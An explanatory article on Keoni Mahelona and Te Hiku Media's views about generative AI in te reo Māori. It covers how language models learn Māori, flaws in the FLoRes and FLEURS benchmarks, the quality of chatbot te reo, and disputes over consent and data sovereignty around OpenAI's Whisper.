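# Keoni Mahelona on generative AI and large language models in te reo Māori

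## Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku Media and the arrival of chatbots that write Māori

Keoni Mahelona is the chief technology officer of Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that builds its own software for te reo Māori (the Māori language, or te reo). He is a persistent critic of how large technology companies handle Indigenous languages. Since late 2022, those companies have offered chatbots that write te reo on request, starting with ChatGPT. Māori experts have since argued over whether the chatbots write te reo well, whether the companies had the right to the data they used, and who should build such systems.

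Mahelona's record on these questions needs careful reading because much of it concerns speech recognition, software that turns recorded speech into text, which works and fails differently from a chatbot. Several of his best-known texts also have co-authors.

### His standing to speak

Mahelona is Kanaka Māoli, or Native Hawaiian, rather than Māori, and comes from Anahola on Kauaʻi, according to the biography published with his *Te Hiku* (2025), a talk to Indigenous researchers at a machine learning conference. He first came to New Zealand as a Fulbright Scholar. In Wellington he met Peter-Lucas Jones, who is Māori, and in 2012 the couple moved to Jones's home town of Kaitāia, where Jones became chief executive of Te Hiku Media. According to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), the technical work began when Jones wanted to put the station's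 archive of recordings online. Neither man liked the idea of giving it to Facebook or YouTube, so Mahelona, who had an engineering background, agreed to lead the work of building their own platform.

In *Rebooting AI for Māori Language Learning*, an episode of the American podcast Radical Imagination, the host asked Mahelona who Māori are and how they lost their language. He first answered that he is Hawaiian and that "really Māori should be the one speaking" about historical injustices. He added that Te Hiku's board, which represents the five tribes of the far north, had backed him to speak on the organisation's behalf.

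He also defers to others on the quality of te reo. In Mozilla's *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023), a podcast episode about speech software, he recalled that some of Te Hiku's data scientists, who were not fluent, had thought OpenAI's speech recogniser alarmingly good. One of the station's language experts immediately saw how poor its te reo was. His authority is therefore strongest on engineering and on how Te Hiku gathers and guards data, while he relies on Māori colleagues for history and good usage. He also has a stake in the outcome. In the same episode he said, "We are absolutely now in competition with these tech companies."

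### How te reo declined and came back

In 1840 some tribes signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, and English gradually took over the local economy. The Native Schools Act of 1867 required schools to teach Māori children in English alone. Schools shamed pupils who spoke te reo, and teachers beat some of them. Mahelona speaks more broadly of acts of government that outlawed the language, but the law the Pulitzer Center names governed schools. Later, as families moved to the cities, the communities where children had learned te reo at home broke up. The Pulitzer Center reports that the share of Māori who spoke the language fell from 90% to 12% within a generation, but doesn't date either figure.

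Māori activists began to reverse the decline in the 1970s. They founded immersion schools for young children and courses for adults, and they marched for te reo to have equal status with English. In 1987 Parliament passed the Māori Language Act, which made te reo an official language. (Mahelona recalled the year as 1984 on Radical Imagination.) In 1990 the government began to fund tribal radio stations, and Te Hiku's went on air that year from what Mahelona describes as a converted portable toilet with an antenna on top of a hill.

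This history affects what "good te reo" means. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, a 2024 paper by Duncan, Leoni, Mahelona and two colleagues, uses the term "native sound" for the speech of elders who grew up in Māori with little influence from English. The four speakers the team chose to represent it were all born before 1930. Most speakers today learned te reo later in life or through immersion schooling, and they sound different. Tribes also have their own accents and idioms, but textbooks often teach one standard version. A program trained on whatever te reo is easiest to find may not learn the kind that Te Hiku most wants to keep.

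The best speaker numbers come from the census, run by the national statistics agency, Stats NZ. Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori's *State of Te Reo Māori Report 2025* (2025), from the government's Māori Language Commission, collects them:

| Census year | People who can converse in te reo | Share of population | Share of Māori |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 160,527 | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| 2013 | 148,395 | 3.5% | 20.9% |
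| 2018 | 185,955 | 4.0% | 20.6% |
| 2023 | 213,849 | 4.3% | 20.5% |

The number of te reo speakers is the highest recorded in these counts, but the share of Māori who speak the language has fallen. In 2018, only 1.8% of Māori adults named te reo as the main language of their household, down from 2.6% in 2013. In RNZ's *Concern over low percentage of Māori speaking te reo* (2024), the data specialist Kirikowhai Mikaere urged caution with the percentages because the census changed its methods between 2013 and 2023.

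The figures also depend on how the question is worded. The census asks in which languages a person could converse "about a lot of everyday things". Stats NZ's General Social Survey, a sample of people aged 15 and over, asks how well they speak te reo, and in 2023, 6.2% said they could speak it at least "fairly well". When a 2021 survey asked the same public servants both questions, 6.0% said they could converse about everyday things and 9.5% said they spoke te reo "fairly well" or better.

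Duncan and colleagues instead count about 71,000 highly proficient speakers, or 1.5% of the population, and 190,000 people who can hold a conversation, or 7%. The 7% is a mistake. The census figures imply a population of about 5 million, and 190,000 is just under 4% of that. The paper's two percentages are also inconsistent with each other, since 71,000 is 1.5% of 4.7 million people but 190,000 is 7% of only 2.7 million.

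### The chatbots arrive

Mahelona's quarrel with the technology companies predates ChatGPT. "Data is the last frontier of colonization," he told the Pulitzer Center's reporter for an article published in April 2022. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, told a conference that big technology companies "didn't (yet) care" about te reo because they saw no economic opportunity, so Te Hiku had to build its own models.

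The American company OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser whose languages include te reo Māori, in September 2022, and ChatGPT before the end of the year. In Te Ao Māori News' *Speaking my indigenous language with new AI* (2023), a journalist who had learned te reo as an adult tried to converse in it with ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, to find out whether they had made such journalists obsolete. By June 2023, the Waikato University computer scientist Te Taka Keegan had asked ChatGPT to write in te reo and judged the result scarily good, according to RNZ's *How will ChatGPT impact te reo Māori?* (2023).

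1News' *AI chat bots can now write in te reo Māori* (2023) followed in July, reporting that ChatGPT could produce essays, poems and emails in te reo, and that chatbots could compose karakia (prayers). Keegan called the technology "a form of colonisation", and the technology ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru warned that companies could attach wrong meanings to words and change the language. Mahelona's part of the report was on a different subject, the consent Te Hiku seeks before it collects recordings and its role as their guardian.

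This alarm applies even when the chatbots write Māori well. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, a Waikato University report, treats their high proficiency as the worrying part, because it signals a loss of Māori control over the language.

### How a language model picks up te reo

A large language model (LLM), the program inside a chatbot, starts with no knowledge of any language. Its developers gather a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. During training, the model repeatedly takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the model would give that token a slightly higher probability next time.

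If each word in "Kei te pai ahau" ("I am well") is one token, an untrained model gives "ahau" almost no chance of following "Kei te pai", while a partly trained one might give it 10%. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is 2.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 90%. By reducing this penalty across a vast body of text, the model learns spelling, word order and which words tend to appear together, without anyone entering rules of grammar. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text.

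Training rewards the model for matching the text, whatever its quality. An elder's story, a learner's homework and a clumsy machine translation all count as correct te reo unless someone filters them out. English has enough good writing to outweigh the bad, but te reo has only some 200,000 speakers, many of whom write mostly in English. If a single badly translated website supplied a fifth of all the te reo a company collected, the model would learn a fifth of its te reo from that site.

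Duncan and colleagues write that crawling the web is cheap for languages with millions of websites, but that Māori does not have the quantity of data that the field expects. For many small languages, most of the early texts that escaped later dilution were written by non-native speakers, and machine translations into these languages are usually poor. Social media is another possible source of te reo, and Keegan suspects that OpenAI took much of its Māori from there.

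Patterns from English or a related language can help a multilingual model make up for the scarcity of Māori text, because it uses the same parameters for every language. In speech software, a Cook Islands researcher who started from Te Hiku's Māori data reached roughly 70% accuracy in a related Polynesian language with only tens of hours of new recordings. However, Duncan and colleagues, quoting other researchers, warn that models trained mainly on English bring an "Anglocentric lens" to other languages. A model may therefore write far better te reo than the small stock of Māori text would suggest, yet still rely on English sentence structures. People have to read its output to find out how often it does so.

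### How speech recognition differs

A speech recogniser learns which sounds go with which letters from many recordings paired with exact transcripts. Te Hiku's difficulty was transcribing its recordings. The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, credits the station with 3,500 hours of audio from native speakers, but a one-hour interview took at least three hours to transcribe, according to Mahelona, and few people understood the elders well enough to do it.

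Many learners could read te reo aloud even if they could not transcribe it, so in 2018 Te Hiku asked them to record themselves reading sentences chosen to cover all the sounds of the language. Dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed for a $5,000 prize. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, which came to 310 hours of paired speech and text.

*Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that OpenAI, by contrast, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours in te reo. That is about 0.2 per cent of the total, but more than four times what Te Hiku's volunteers recorded in their ten days. Te Hiku's advantage was that it knew its recordings. Mahelona says that when one of Te Hiku's models makes an error, the team can often trace it to the data responsible.

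Speech recognition also has a right answer, namely the words that the speaker said, which makes scoring simple. The standard score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words actually spoken

If a speaker says "Kei te pai ahau" and the software writes "Kei te pae", it has substituted "pae" for "pai" and deleted "ahau". Two errors in four spoken words make a word error rate of 50%. Inserted words also count as errors, so the rate can exceed 100%. Mahelona puts the rate for Te Hiku's early recogniser at around 15%, or about one word in seven. The Pulitzer Center's figure of 86% accuracy is nearly the same result, since it implies an error rate of about 14%.

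The score depends on an agreed spelling. In a strict count, "tīno" for "tino" is one wrong word, though the only error is a macron, the bar that marks a long vowel. Te Hiku's transcribers spelled inconsistently at first, so its language experts wrote guidelines.

No such score works for a chatbot's open-ended writing, because a request for a letter of thanks in te reo has many good answers. A letter can also have no spelling mistakes and still read like English in Māori words. So we can't judge how well a chatbot writes from Whisper's errors or Te Hiku's successes with speech.

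### His public statements since 2023

Most of the entries below concern speech. The 1News report is the clearest example of a chatbot story, but even there Mahelona talked about data and transcription.

- By 8 February 2023, on speech: Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI’s Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, challenged OpenAI's right to its Indigenous recordings. The essay has four authors. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) linked to it on that date, and the Social Science Research Council reposted it on 2 March.
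- 4 July 2023, in a report on chatbots: he told 1News about consent, guardianship and the use of speech transcription to open up archives.
- 21 November 2023, on speech and machine translation: he discussed Whisper and the harm that unreliable translation tools can do, in the Mozilla podcast.
- 28 February 2024, on speech: Waatea News' *Keoni Maholena* (2024) (the misspelling is in the title) was a radio interview about Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language platform.
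- 2024, on speech: he and four colleagues published their paper on a Māori benchmark, a fixed set of test material for scoring models. It discusses LLMs in passing.
- 3 December 2025, on Te Hiku's work: he gave his invited talk to the Indigenous researchers' event.
- 16 May 2026, on AI in general: he appeared with Jones and the journalist Karen Hao at the Auckland Writers Festival's *Hope in the Machine* (2026).
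- 15 September 2026, on Indigenous language technology in general: he recorded Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Big Tech Colon-AI-lism* (2026), a podcast episode built around a paper on how AI performs in Indigenous languages of the Americas. It came out on 30 September.

Two interviews are undated. The Radical Imagination episode is mostly about speech. The Tech Won't Save Us interview, *Big Tech Won't Revitalize Indigenous Languages*, links to the Whisper essay, so it must have come later.

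## Whether the Māori that chatbots write is good Māori

People who criticise a chatbot's te reo often mix two complaints. One is that the Māori has bad grammar, ill-chosen words or false statements about a tribe. The other is that it is fluent but flat, because everyone gets the same standard form wherever their family comes from. Counting mistakes would test the first complaint, and a better model might fix them. But a chatbot can write flat Māori without making mistakes, and learners are more likely to copy one that writes well.

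### Mahelona on errors and on dialect

Mahelona is not known to have publicly assessed the quality of any chatbot's written te reo. His remarks about errors mostly concern speech, as in his story of the Te Hiku language expert who saw at once how poor Whisper's Māori was. In *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), he and six colleagues warn that poor training data can lead a model to repeat grammatical errors. They were writing about speech recognition, but the warning holds for any model that learns by imitation, including those behind chatbots.

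They also describe a decision about dialect. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo", though the spelling stays the same. A new version of Te Hiku's recogniser had a lower overall error rate but had begun to transcribe such words wrongly, turning "whakamua" (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. It also confused "ko" and "kua", two words that can open a sentence.

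The team was willing to release a model that mixed up "ko" and "kua", because the sentence was grammatical with either word, but refused to release one that failed on the speech of the far north, however low its error rate. The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English recordings, which included words like "happy", had led the model to write every spoken "h" as "h". They fixed the fault by adding about 90 hours of recordings with many regional accents and over 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English.

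Mahelona and his colleagues treated the loss of a dialect as worse than some outright mistakes. Their example applies only partly to chatbots. The repaired speech recogniser writes "whakarongo" however the speaker pronounces it, so the standard spelling hides the dialect's pronunciation. In a chatbot's text, dialect would have to show in the choice of words and idioms.

Peter-Lucas Jones has made the case against bad Māori more bluntly than Mahelona has. Speaking about pronunciation in 2024, he said that "purposefully doing harm to a language" is sometimes worse than doing nothing, Scoop reported.

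### The flaws in two test sets

Mahelona's fullest published criticism of bad written Māori is in the 2024 benchmark paper he co-wrote. Duncan and colleagues examined two test sets that developers use to score multilingual models. FLoRes-101 consists of 3,001 sentences from Wikipedia, which professional translators put into 101 languages. FLEURS takes 2,009 of those sentences and adds recordings of people reading them aloud. The Te Hiku team assessed the Māori as it would assess a student's work, and found mistakes typical of beginners and intermediate learners:

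| Fault | Example | The team's comment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word | "taumaha" for heavy traffic | It means physically or emotionally heavy; "opuru" or "kūkā" would suit congestion |
| English sentence pattern | "Mai i tērā wā" for "from that time" | "Mai" stands in for the English "from"; the phrase is better without it |
| Misused particles | "i", "ki" and "mō" in a sentence about students working at their own pace | Learners do this when they translate literally |
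| Misplaced macrons | "ēngari", "tōnā", "tāunga" | The correct forms are "engari", "tōna" and "taunga" |

Macrons can change the meaning of a Māori word. "Keke" means "cake", "kēkē" means "armpit" and "kekē" means "to creak", as Laurie Winkless (2026) explains in IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*.

The team also objected to the content. Only four passages mention Māori people, and all four are about their arrival in New Zealand about 800 years ago. The rest is formal, encyclopaedic prose with nothing about Māori life today, so a model could do well on it without handling everyday conversation. FLEURS appears to use only four Māori readers, and the team thought two of them pronounced Māori poorly. One reader read "hiahia" (want) as "haehae" (slash) in a sentence about what a teacher wants. Only 421 of the 1,211 sentences in the Māori part of FLEURS are unique.

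These examples are convincing, but Duncan and colleagues don't give an error rate. They write of "several" grammatical errors and "a large number" of wrong macrons, so a tenth of the sentences could be bad, or most of them. They also don't report having outside experts mark the same sentences. Their warning against benchmarks made by machine translation is sound, but it doesn't apply to FLoRes-101, which people translated. The paper therefore shows that two yardsticks are faulty, but it doesn't measure the te reo of ChatGPT or any other chatbot.

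### How a bad yardstick rewards bad Māori

A faulty test set matters because an automatic score usually measures how closely a model's output matches a reference translation. *ChatGPT MT* (2023) was an early study that scored chatbots on translation, language by language. On one such measure, ChatGPT scored 6.2 for Hausa, a West African language, against 15.7 for the newer GPT-4 and 30.6 for Google's translator. Developers have long since replaced those models, but the example shows how a score can rank systems without any Hausa speaker having to read their output.

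The reference itself can contain mistakes. FLoRes-101, for example, has the phrase "He tīno akiaki ana", where "tīno" should be "tino". If the score were simply the share of words that match, a model that wrote the phrase correctly would get 75%, while one that copied the mistake would get 100%. Real measures also compare parts of words, so a one-macron difference would lower the score by less, but copying the mistake would still score higher. Similarly, a model that chose a proper word for congested traffic would lose marks for not writing "taumaha". A developer who picked the highest-scoring version could therefore choose one that had learned the translator's errors.

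Te Hiku saw something similar in speech, where its recogniser did worse on FLEURS as it got better at recognising elders' speech. Duncan and colleagues suggest this is because FLEURS contains no speech of that kind.

The sentences can also enter a model directly. According to *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, researchers at Waikato University fine-tuned small models on FLEURS. They also found that the Māori section of C4, a large public collection of web text, was poor and that much of it was not Māori. This work does not show what OpenAI or its rivals trained on.

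### What the early chatbots got wrong

The earliest direct evidence about chatbots is a test that Karaitiana Taiuru ran in ChatGPT's first months. The model has since been replaced several times, so the test is out of date. In *Māori culture and language observations with ChatGPT*, Taiuru describes asking ChatGPT for a karakia to Tangaroa, the god of the sea. It produced fourteen lines with no macrons, and seven of them were the same sentence, roughly "we must strengthen our seas". When he asked for a karakia to Rongo, the god of the kūmara (sweet potato), it produced almost the same text with "food" in place of "sea". Taiuru still thought it remarkable that the program could attempt a karakia at all.

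ChatGPT did worse on Taiuru's own tribe, Ngāi Tahu. When he asked for a pepeha, the formal introduction in which people name their mountain, river and tribe, it gave Waitaki and Puketeraki as mountains. Waitaki is a river and Puketeraki is a marae (a tribal meeting place). It also couldn't find any notable person called Tahupōtiki, the tribe's founding ancestor. Taiuru pointed out that descendants who didn't know their own pepeha would probably miss the mistakes. He found its answers correct on more general matters, including the demigod Māui and common slurs against Māori. Its grammar lessons were simple but good enough for a beginner, but it failed to write essays in te reo.

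Joel Maxwell, the journalist who tried to converse with two chatbots in March 2023, described the te reo of one of them, ChatGPT, as clunky but intelligible in his essay for Te Ao Māori News. ChatGPT listed the four tribes neighbouring his own, Te Rarawa, as subtribes of Te Rarawa. As the conversation went on, it kept repeating "whakapau kaha", meaning to put in effort. The same phrase opens the second line of both of Taiuru's karakia. Two testers are a small sample, but the repetition suggests that the model reused a few stock expressions where its Māori was weak.

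Microsoft's Bing chatbot impressed Maxwell far more. He noticed no factual errors and thought it could pass for a Māori speaker in a typed conversation. Still, he described what it could supply as "basic McMāori", criticising its flatness. He had been learning te reo for about five years, so a native speaker might have noticed more.

### How good they are now

Te Taka Keegan called ChatGPT's te reo "scarily good" in June 2023, only months after Taiuru had found it unable to write an essay. Keegan works on Māori language technology, so his verdict deserves more weight than a casual user's. He told RNZ that because ChatGPT's te reo was good, the language could sooner or later shift from a traditional reo to a ChatGPT version. His fear depends on the quality being high, so it isn't evidence that chatbots write broken Māori. RNZ didn't report what he asked ChatGPT to write or how he judged the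 result, so his verdict is an expert's impression.

Keegan was slightly more reserved. He told members of Parliament in August 2025 that overseas chatbots could already speak te reo but did not necessarily get everything right, according to Royal Society Te Apārangi's *AI at work in Aotearoa*. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) went further, saying that overseas apps "routinely mistranslate te reo and karakia", but named no app and gave no example. In May 2026 Winkless wrote that ChatGPT answers fluently in the standardised te reo of schools and national television, and that Claude and Perplexity can do the same.

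There seems to be no published study in which fluent speakers grade the te reo of the leading 2026 models without knowing which model wrote what. The existing formal tests fall short of that in different ways.

*BYOL* (2026) describes a method for adding poorly supported languages to existing models, with Māori as one of its cases. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect where guessing would score 50%, the two adapted models scored about 66% in Māori. None of the other models in the comparison, including several ordinary open models that hadn't been adapted, passed 55%. But models taking XCOPA only choose between two answers, so their scores don't measure how well they write te reo.

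The researchers also compared written answers. The larger adapted model matched GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the judge was GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model. The result therefore shows which Māori a chatbot rates highly. If chatbots share a standard style, such a judge may well give that style higher scores and give lower scores to a regional idiom that was rare in its training data.

Results in Fijian, a distant relative of te reo, are another reason not to infer good grammar from smooth translation. The M-GATE benchmark, built by the translation company RWS, tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical, so guessing again scores about 50%. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the best translator of the 70 models tested but scored below chance on Fijian grammar, and that Meta's Muse Spark scored 23%.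 Ignorance alone can't explain a score that far below 50%. Either the model has consistently learned the wrong rules or some of the test's answers are wrong, which is the problem Duncan and colleagues found in Māori. Only Fijian speakers could say which explanation is right, and either way the results don't transfer directly to te reo.

Te reo is not the only language without a proper test. In November 2025 an article from RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, said that nobody had yet comprehensively analysed how well AI models understand Irish. It warned that releasing chatbots without such checks could erode the language's quality.

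### One Māori for everyone

In *Te reo Māori revitalisation and adaption with AI*, Taiuru traces standard Māori to missionary translations, which made one dialect the standard. Duncan and colleagues add that government policy made the language more uniform as the number of speakers shrank. They argue that the revival is now reversing this, as tribes bring back regional words and phrases long out of use. If they are right, chatbots that write only standard Māori have arrived just as regional variety is recovering.

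Dialect matters to many speakers because it tells a listener where someone comes from. Soutar, whom Microsoft's *How AI is helping Māori recover their own voices* (2024) quotes, says that a host who acknowledges visitors' ancestry on a marae should not do so without the right dialect. "It's strange to speak about your own history in someone else's voice," he says. Yet he disagrees with people who worry about the big global AI models, so caring about dialect does not commit anyone to Keegan's fears. (The article appeared on the website of a company that sells such models.)

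According to Royal Society Te Apārangi, Keegan told the members of Parliament that if children learn their reo from AI, they will speak and think about Māori culture differently, and the local dialects that are integral to tribal identity will be lost. At the same event he played them a synthetic voice that his team had built in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect. *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) describes the voice as meant to help preserve regional speech.

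The mechanism is plausible because a language model tends to produce whatever is most common in its data, and schoolbooks, official documents and translations mostly use standard forms. A word that only one tribe uses will seldom be the most likely choice. Local tools don't automatically avoid this problem. Duncan and colleagues admit that Te Hiku's own test set leans towards the dialect of the far north.

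Accurate text can also lack authority. Kevin Shedlock, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, told The Spinoff that the meaning of knowledge shifts when nobody in the community has vouched for it as correct and true. By that standard, even a faultless karakia from a chatbot would need someone in the community to vouch for it. The Waikato report uses the name "ChatGPT reo" for well-formed but culturally inauthentic Māori, but it contains no test of ChatGPT. The small open models that its researchers did test were often plainly wrong, and one described the Treaty of Waitangi as an agreement between the governments of India and Asia.

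New Zealand is short of te reo teachers, so a chatbot that writes standard Māori may still help learners who have no one to talk to. Sonny Ngatai, a campaigner for the language, told RNZ in 2023 that he wanted to see te reo everywhere, from the backs of chocolate bars to ChatGPT. A chatbot could in principle write in a tribe's own dialect if a user asked for it, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether any can.

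The evidence now supports the complaint about flatness better than the complaint about broken Māori. The detailed accounts of a leading chatbot garbling te reo date from early 2023, and Keegan was already praising ChatGPT's quality by that June. Chatbots may well still make errors about particular tribes, since little has been written about many of them, but no one has published a recent count. On flatness, Keegan's warnings and Winkless's description both suggest that the chatbots write good standard Māori. Keegan predicts that this will do harm, but no study has yet shown speakers or learners giving up their dialect for a chatbot's.

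## Whether companies had the right to use Māori language data

Mahelona's main objection is to how technology companies got Māori language data, so even a chatbot that wrote faultless te reo in every dialect would not resolve it. He has usually made this case about speech recordings or data in general, but it applies equally to the text used to train chatbots because it doesn't depend on the form of the data.

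### From land to data

Mahelona starts from land. "They've taken all our land and now they're after our data," he told Radical Imagination, calling data "the final frontier of colonization". In his account, Indigenous people have a duty to protect land whether or not they own it. Te Hiku already had protocols for that kind of care and applied them to its recordings. (The similar line "Data is like our land and natural resources" is Karaitiana Taiuru's. He said it to Rina Chandran, whose article also ran as Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*.)

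He then argues that companies take the data without asking. He told Radical Imagination that they also hire third parties to solicit data from Indigenous communities, so that people don't know who wants it, though he named no company. Companies do sometimes ask, at least when an archive is closed to them. Peter-Lucas Jones told Context that Te Hiku had turned down several that wanted to commercialise its data.

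The companies then sell what they make from the data. In McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty*, Mahelona describes colonisers who stole a language through generations of abuse and would now "turn around and sell it back to us". The community gets no control over the product and no income from it, so it gains neither the guardianship of data nor the opportunities for Indigenous people that Mahelona's 2022 slides list among the aims of digital sovereignty.

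The comparison with land is weakest as an argument about theft, because a broadcaster still has all its recordings after a company copies them, whereas a family that loses its farm no longer has it. The comparison works better as an argument about authority, because the broadcaster loses any say over how its recordings are used. It may also lose customers if it hopes to sell a transcription service and a free one appears.

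Mahelona also warns about surveillance. He told Radical Imagination that training models to understand minority languages might be important "if you want to surveil a particular ethnic group". Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga Licence, the terms on which it shares its data and tools, forbids using them for surveillance. He gave no example of anyone using a model to spy on Māori, and almost all speakers of te reo also speak English, which software already handles well. The danger is greater for peoples whose language the authorities can't otherwise understand. Asking for consent wouldn't remove the danger, since a government could misuse a model built with everyone's permission.

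### The Whisper essay

Mahelona, Gianna Leoni, Suzanne Duncan and Miles Thompson made the argument most fully in an essay about Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which they had published by February 2023. They began by asking why Whisper had drawn so little criticism when image generators were under attack for appropriating artists' work.

Their evidence came from OpenAI's figures. Besides the 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, Whisper's training data included 338 hours of Hawaiian, Mahelona's ancestral language. According to the extracts in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, the authors found no explicit statement of where the recordings came from and inferred that OpenAI had scraped them from the web. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, OpenAI's researchers thank "the millions of people who were involved in creating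 the data".

The essay's central passage, which Willison quoted when he linked to it, puts three questions to the makers of Whisper and of FLEURS, the speech test set:

1. Where did they get their Indigenous data?
2. Who gave them access to it?
3. Who gave them the right to make a derived work from it, and then to release that work as open source?

Only the first question has even a partial public answer, which is that the data came from the web. A few months later, Te Taka Keegan asked the same question about ChatGPT's written Māori, RNZ reported. On the second question, anyone can play a video on a public website, but that doesn't mean its owner has agreed to let a company train software on it. The third question concerns OpenAI's decision to let anyone download Whisper, which many programmers would count in the company's favour. The essay argued that this made matters worse, because OpenAI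 had given away something that was not its to give. It also warned that authoritarian governments could adapt the free model to listen in on Indigenous groups.

Mahelona and three co-authors concluded in an essay that the communities the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. "Ultimately, it is up to Māori to decide whether Siri should speak Māori," they wrote, referring to Apple's voice assistant. Context attributes the sentence to Jones, but the essay came first, so the sentence belongs to all four authors.

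### The better model they would not use

Mahelona and colleagues wrote that they had been excited by the chance to turn Whisper into a bilingual model for Māori and English. They fine-tuned it on recordings that Te Hiku holds under its licence. According to an online summary of their essay, the word error rate fell significantly, and the new model added punctuation and transcribed speech more faithfully. They still said they would not deploy such a model.

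Other published results suggest how much fine-tuning can help. OpenAI's researchers reported that the best version of Whisper got 38.5% of words wrong on the Māori part of the FLEURS test set, against 4.2% on the English part. The "small" version got 59.5% of the Māori words wrong. Another developer fine-tuned that version on FLEURS and published it as *Whisper Small Maori*, with an error rate of 30.5%, about half the original. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because developers clean up text in different ways before counting errors. Te Hiku's experts also later found that the Māori in FLEURS was full of mistakes. Still, the example shows that anyone with a modest amount of data can build on Whisper's te reo without asking Māori.

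The summary gives two reasons for Te Hiku's refusal: the ethics of using a model built on extracted data, and possible harm to Indigenous languages. Fewer errors would reduce some of the harm but wouldn't change how OpenAI had obtained the recordings. So for Mahelona and his co-authors, good output does not make up for missing consent, and the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that wrote excellent Māori.

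The refusal is good evidence that Te Hiku meant what it said, because it gave up a tool that worked, but it doesn't prove that Te Hiku was right. Refusing was also easier for Te Hiku than it would be for most communities, since it already had its own speech recogniser. A small language group with no engineers would face a harder choice.

### The request to remove Māori

On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, mmitchell cited the essay in *Māori language governance & removal*. In it, mmitchell proposed working with Māori on how their data could be used, and retraining Whisper without te reo before releasing it again.

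Another user, sanchit-gandhi, replied that the request was on the page of an English-only version. But OpenAI had trained the multilingual versions on about 1,400 hours of Māori audio, which it had scraped from the web like the rest of its audio. It had released the models without the data, so only OpenAI could retrain them.

He offered a workaround that stops Whisper from selecting Māori as the language to transcribe. Before transcribing, Whisper assigns a probability to each language it supports and selects one. A user can set the logarithm of the probability for Māori to minus infinity, which makes the probability zero. Whatever the model learned from the recordings still remains in its parameters, and the change affects only that user's copy.

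Mahelona then joined the discussion, writing that he wanted OpenAI's sources and methods made known and was not asking for access to the data. He asked the same about FLEURS. sanchit-gandhi pointed him to the paper describing it and said OpenAI had used FLEURS to test Whisper, not to train it. Nobody in the thread answered for OpenAI, which also didn't respond when Context asked for comment.

Te reo made up only about 0.2% of Whisper's training audio, so leaving it out would have made little difference to the product as a whole. But once the models were public, retraining them without te reo would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. Companies therefore have to ask for consent before release if a refusal is to have any effect.

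### Who said that no profit returns to Māori

In the July 2023 1News report on chatbots that write te reo, Keegan, not Mahelona, complained about OpenAI that "none of that profit is going back to Māori". Mahelona's view was compatible with Keegan's. He said Te Hiku does not take data first and then let people opt out, because "we always ask people permission, rather than forgiveness".

Keegan also said that OpenAI was projected to make a billion dollars in profit the following year. He probably meant revenue, since the company was losing money, but his point doesn't depend on the figure. If te reo had made up roughly 0.2% of ChatGPT's training text, as it did of Whisper's audio, a proportional share of a billion dollars would be about $2 million. The real share of text is unknown and probably much smaller.

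The small share also counts against Jones's claim to an Indigenous business forum that "There is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data" (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*). Companies could build chatbots without te reo, but they would need it to build ones that write te reo, and that is a good enough reason for Māori to want a say.

### Whether anyone can own a language

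The main opposing argument also comes from Māori experts. In Te Ao Māori News' *Can AI help keep te reo alive?*, published for Māori Language Week in September 2025, Taiuru said, "A language can't be owned by one person – it's not a property right." In his earlier article on ChatGPT, he called te reo public property because it is an official language, and recalled reading two legal opinions that nobody can own it. He named neither opinion, so outsiders can't check their reasoning, but the conclusion is hard to dispute because no one needs a licence to speak Māori.

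Much of Mahelona's case still holds despite this argument, because the essay's three questions are about recordings that particular people made, and someone can hold rights in a recording even though no one owns the words in it. Taiuru himself wrote that training on textbooks and course material creates copyright problems. Te Hiku doesn't claim to own the language either or, in Māori terms, even its data.

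His objection is stronger against another line in the essay, "only Māori should be selling Māori language as a service". This claim is about the language itself, and taken literally it would rule out a non-Māori company that paid every speaker and obtained every permission, and perhaps a non-Māori teacher who charged for lessons. The essay's defence is that non-Māori once tried to make the language extinct. That is a moral argument about who should benefit, and it needs more support than the argument about consent.

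Taiuru also told Te Ao Māori News that the companies have "got our language already". Ngahiwi Apanui, the chief executive of the Māori Language Commission, said in te reo that the horse had already bolted. Both are right about the models already released, but having taken data before doesn't give companies a right to take more. They also don't have all of it. Te Hiku holds some 3,500 hours of speech from native speakers, about two and a half times as much te reo as Whisper was trained on. In the same report Leoni said, also in te reo, that data should stay in a dedicated place in New Zealand and that paying overseas companies to do the work would be wrong.

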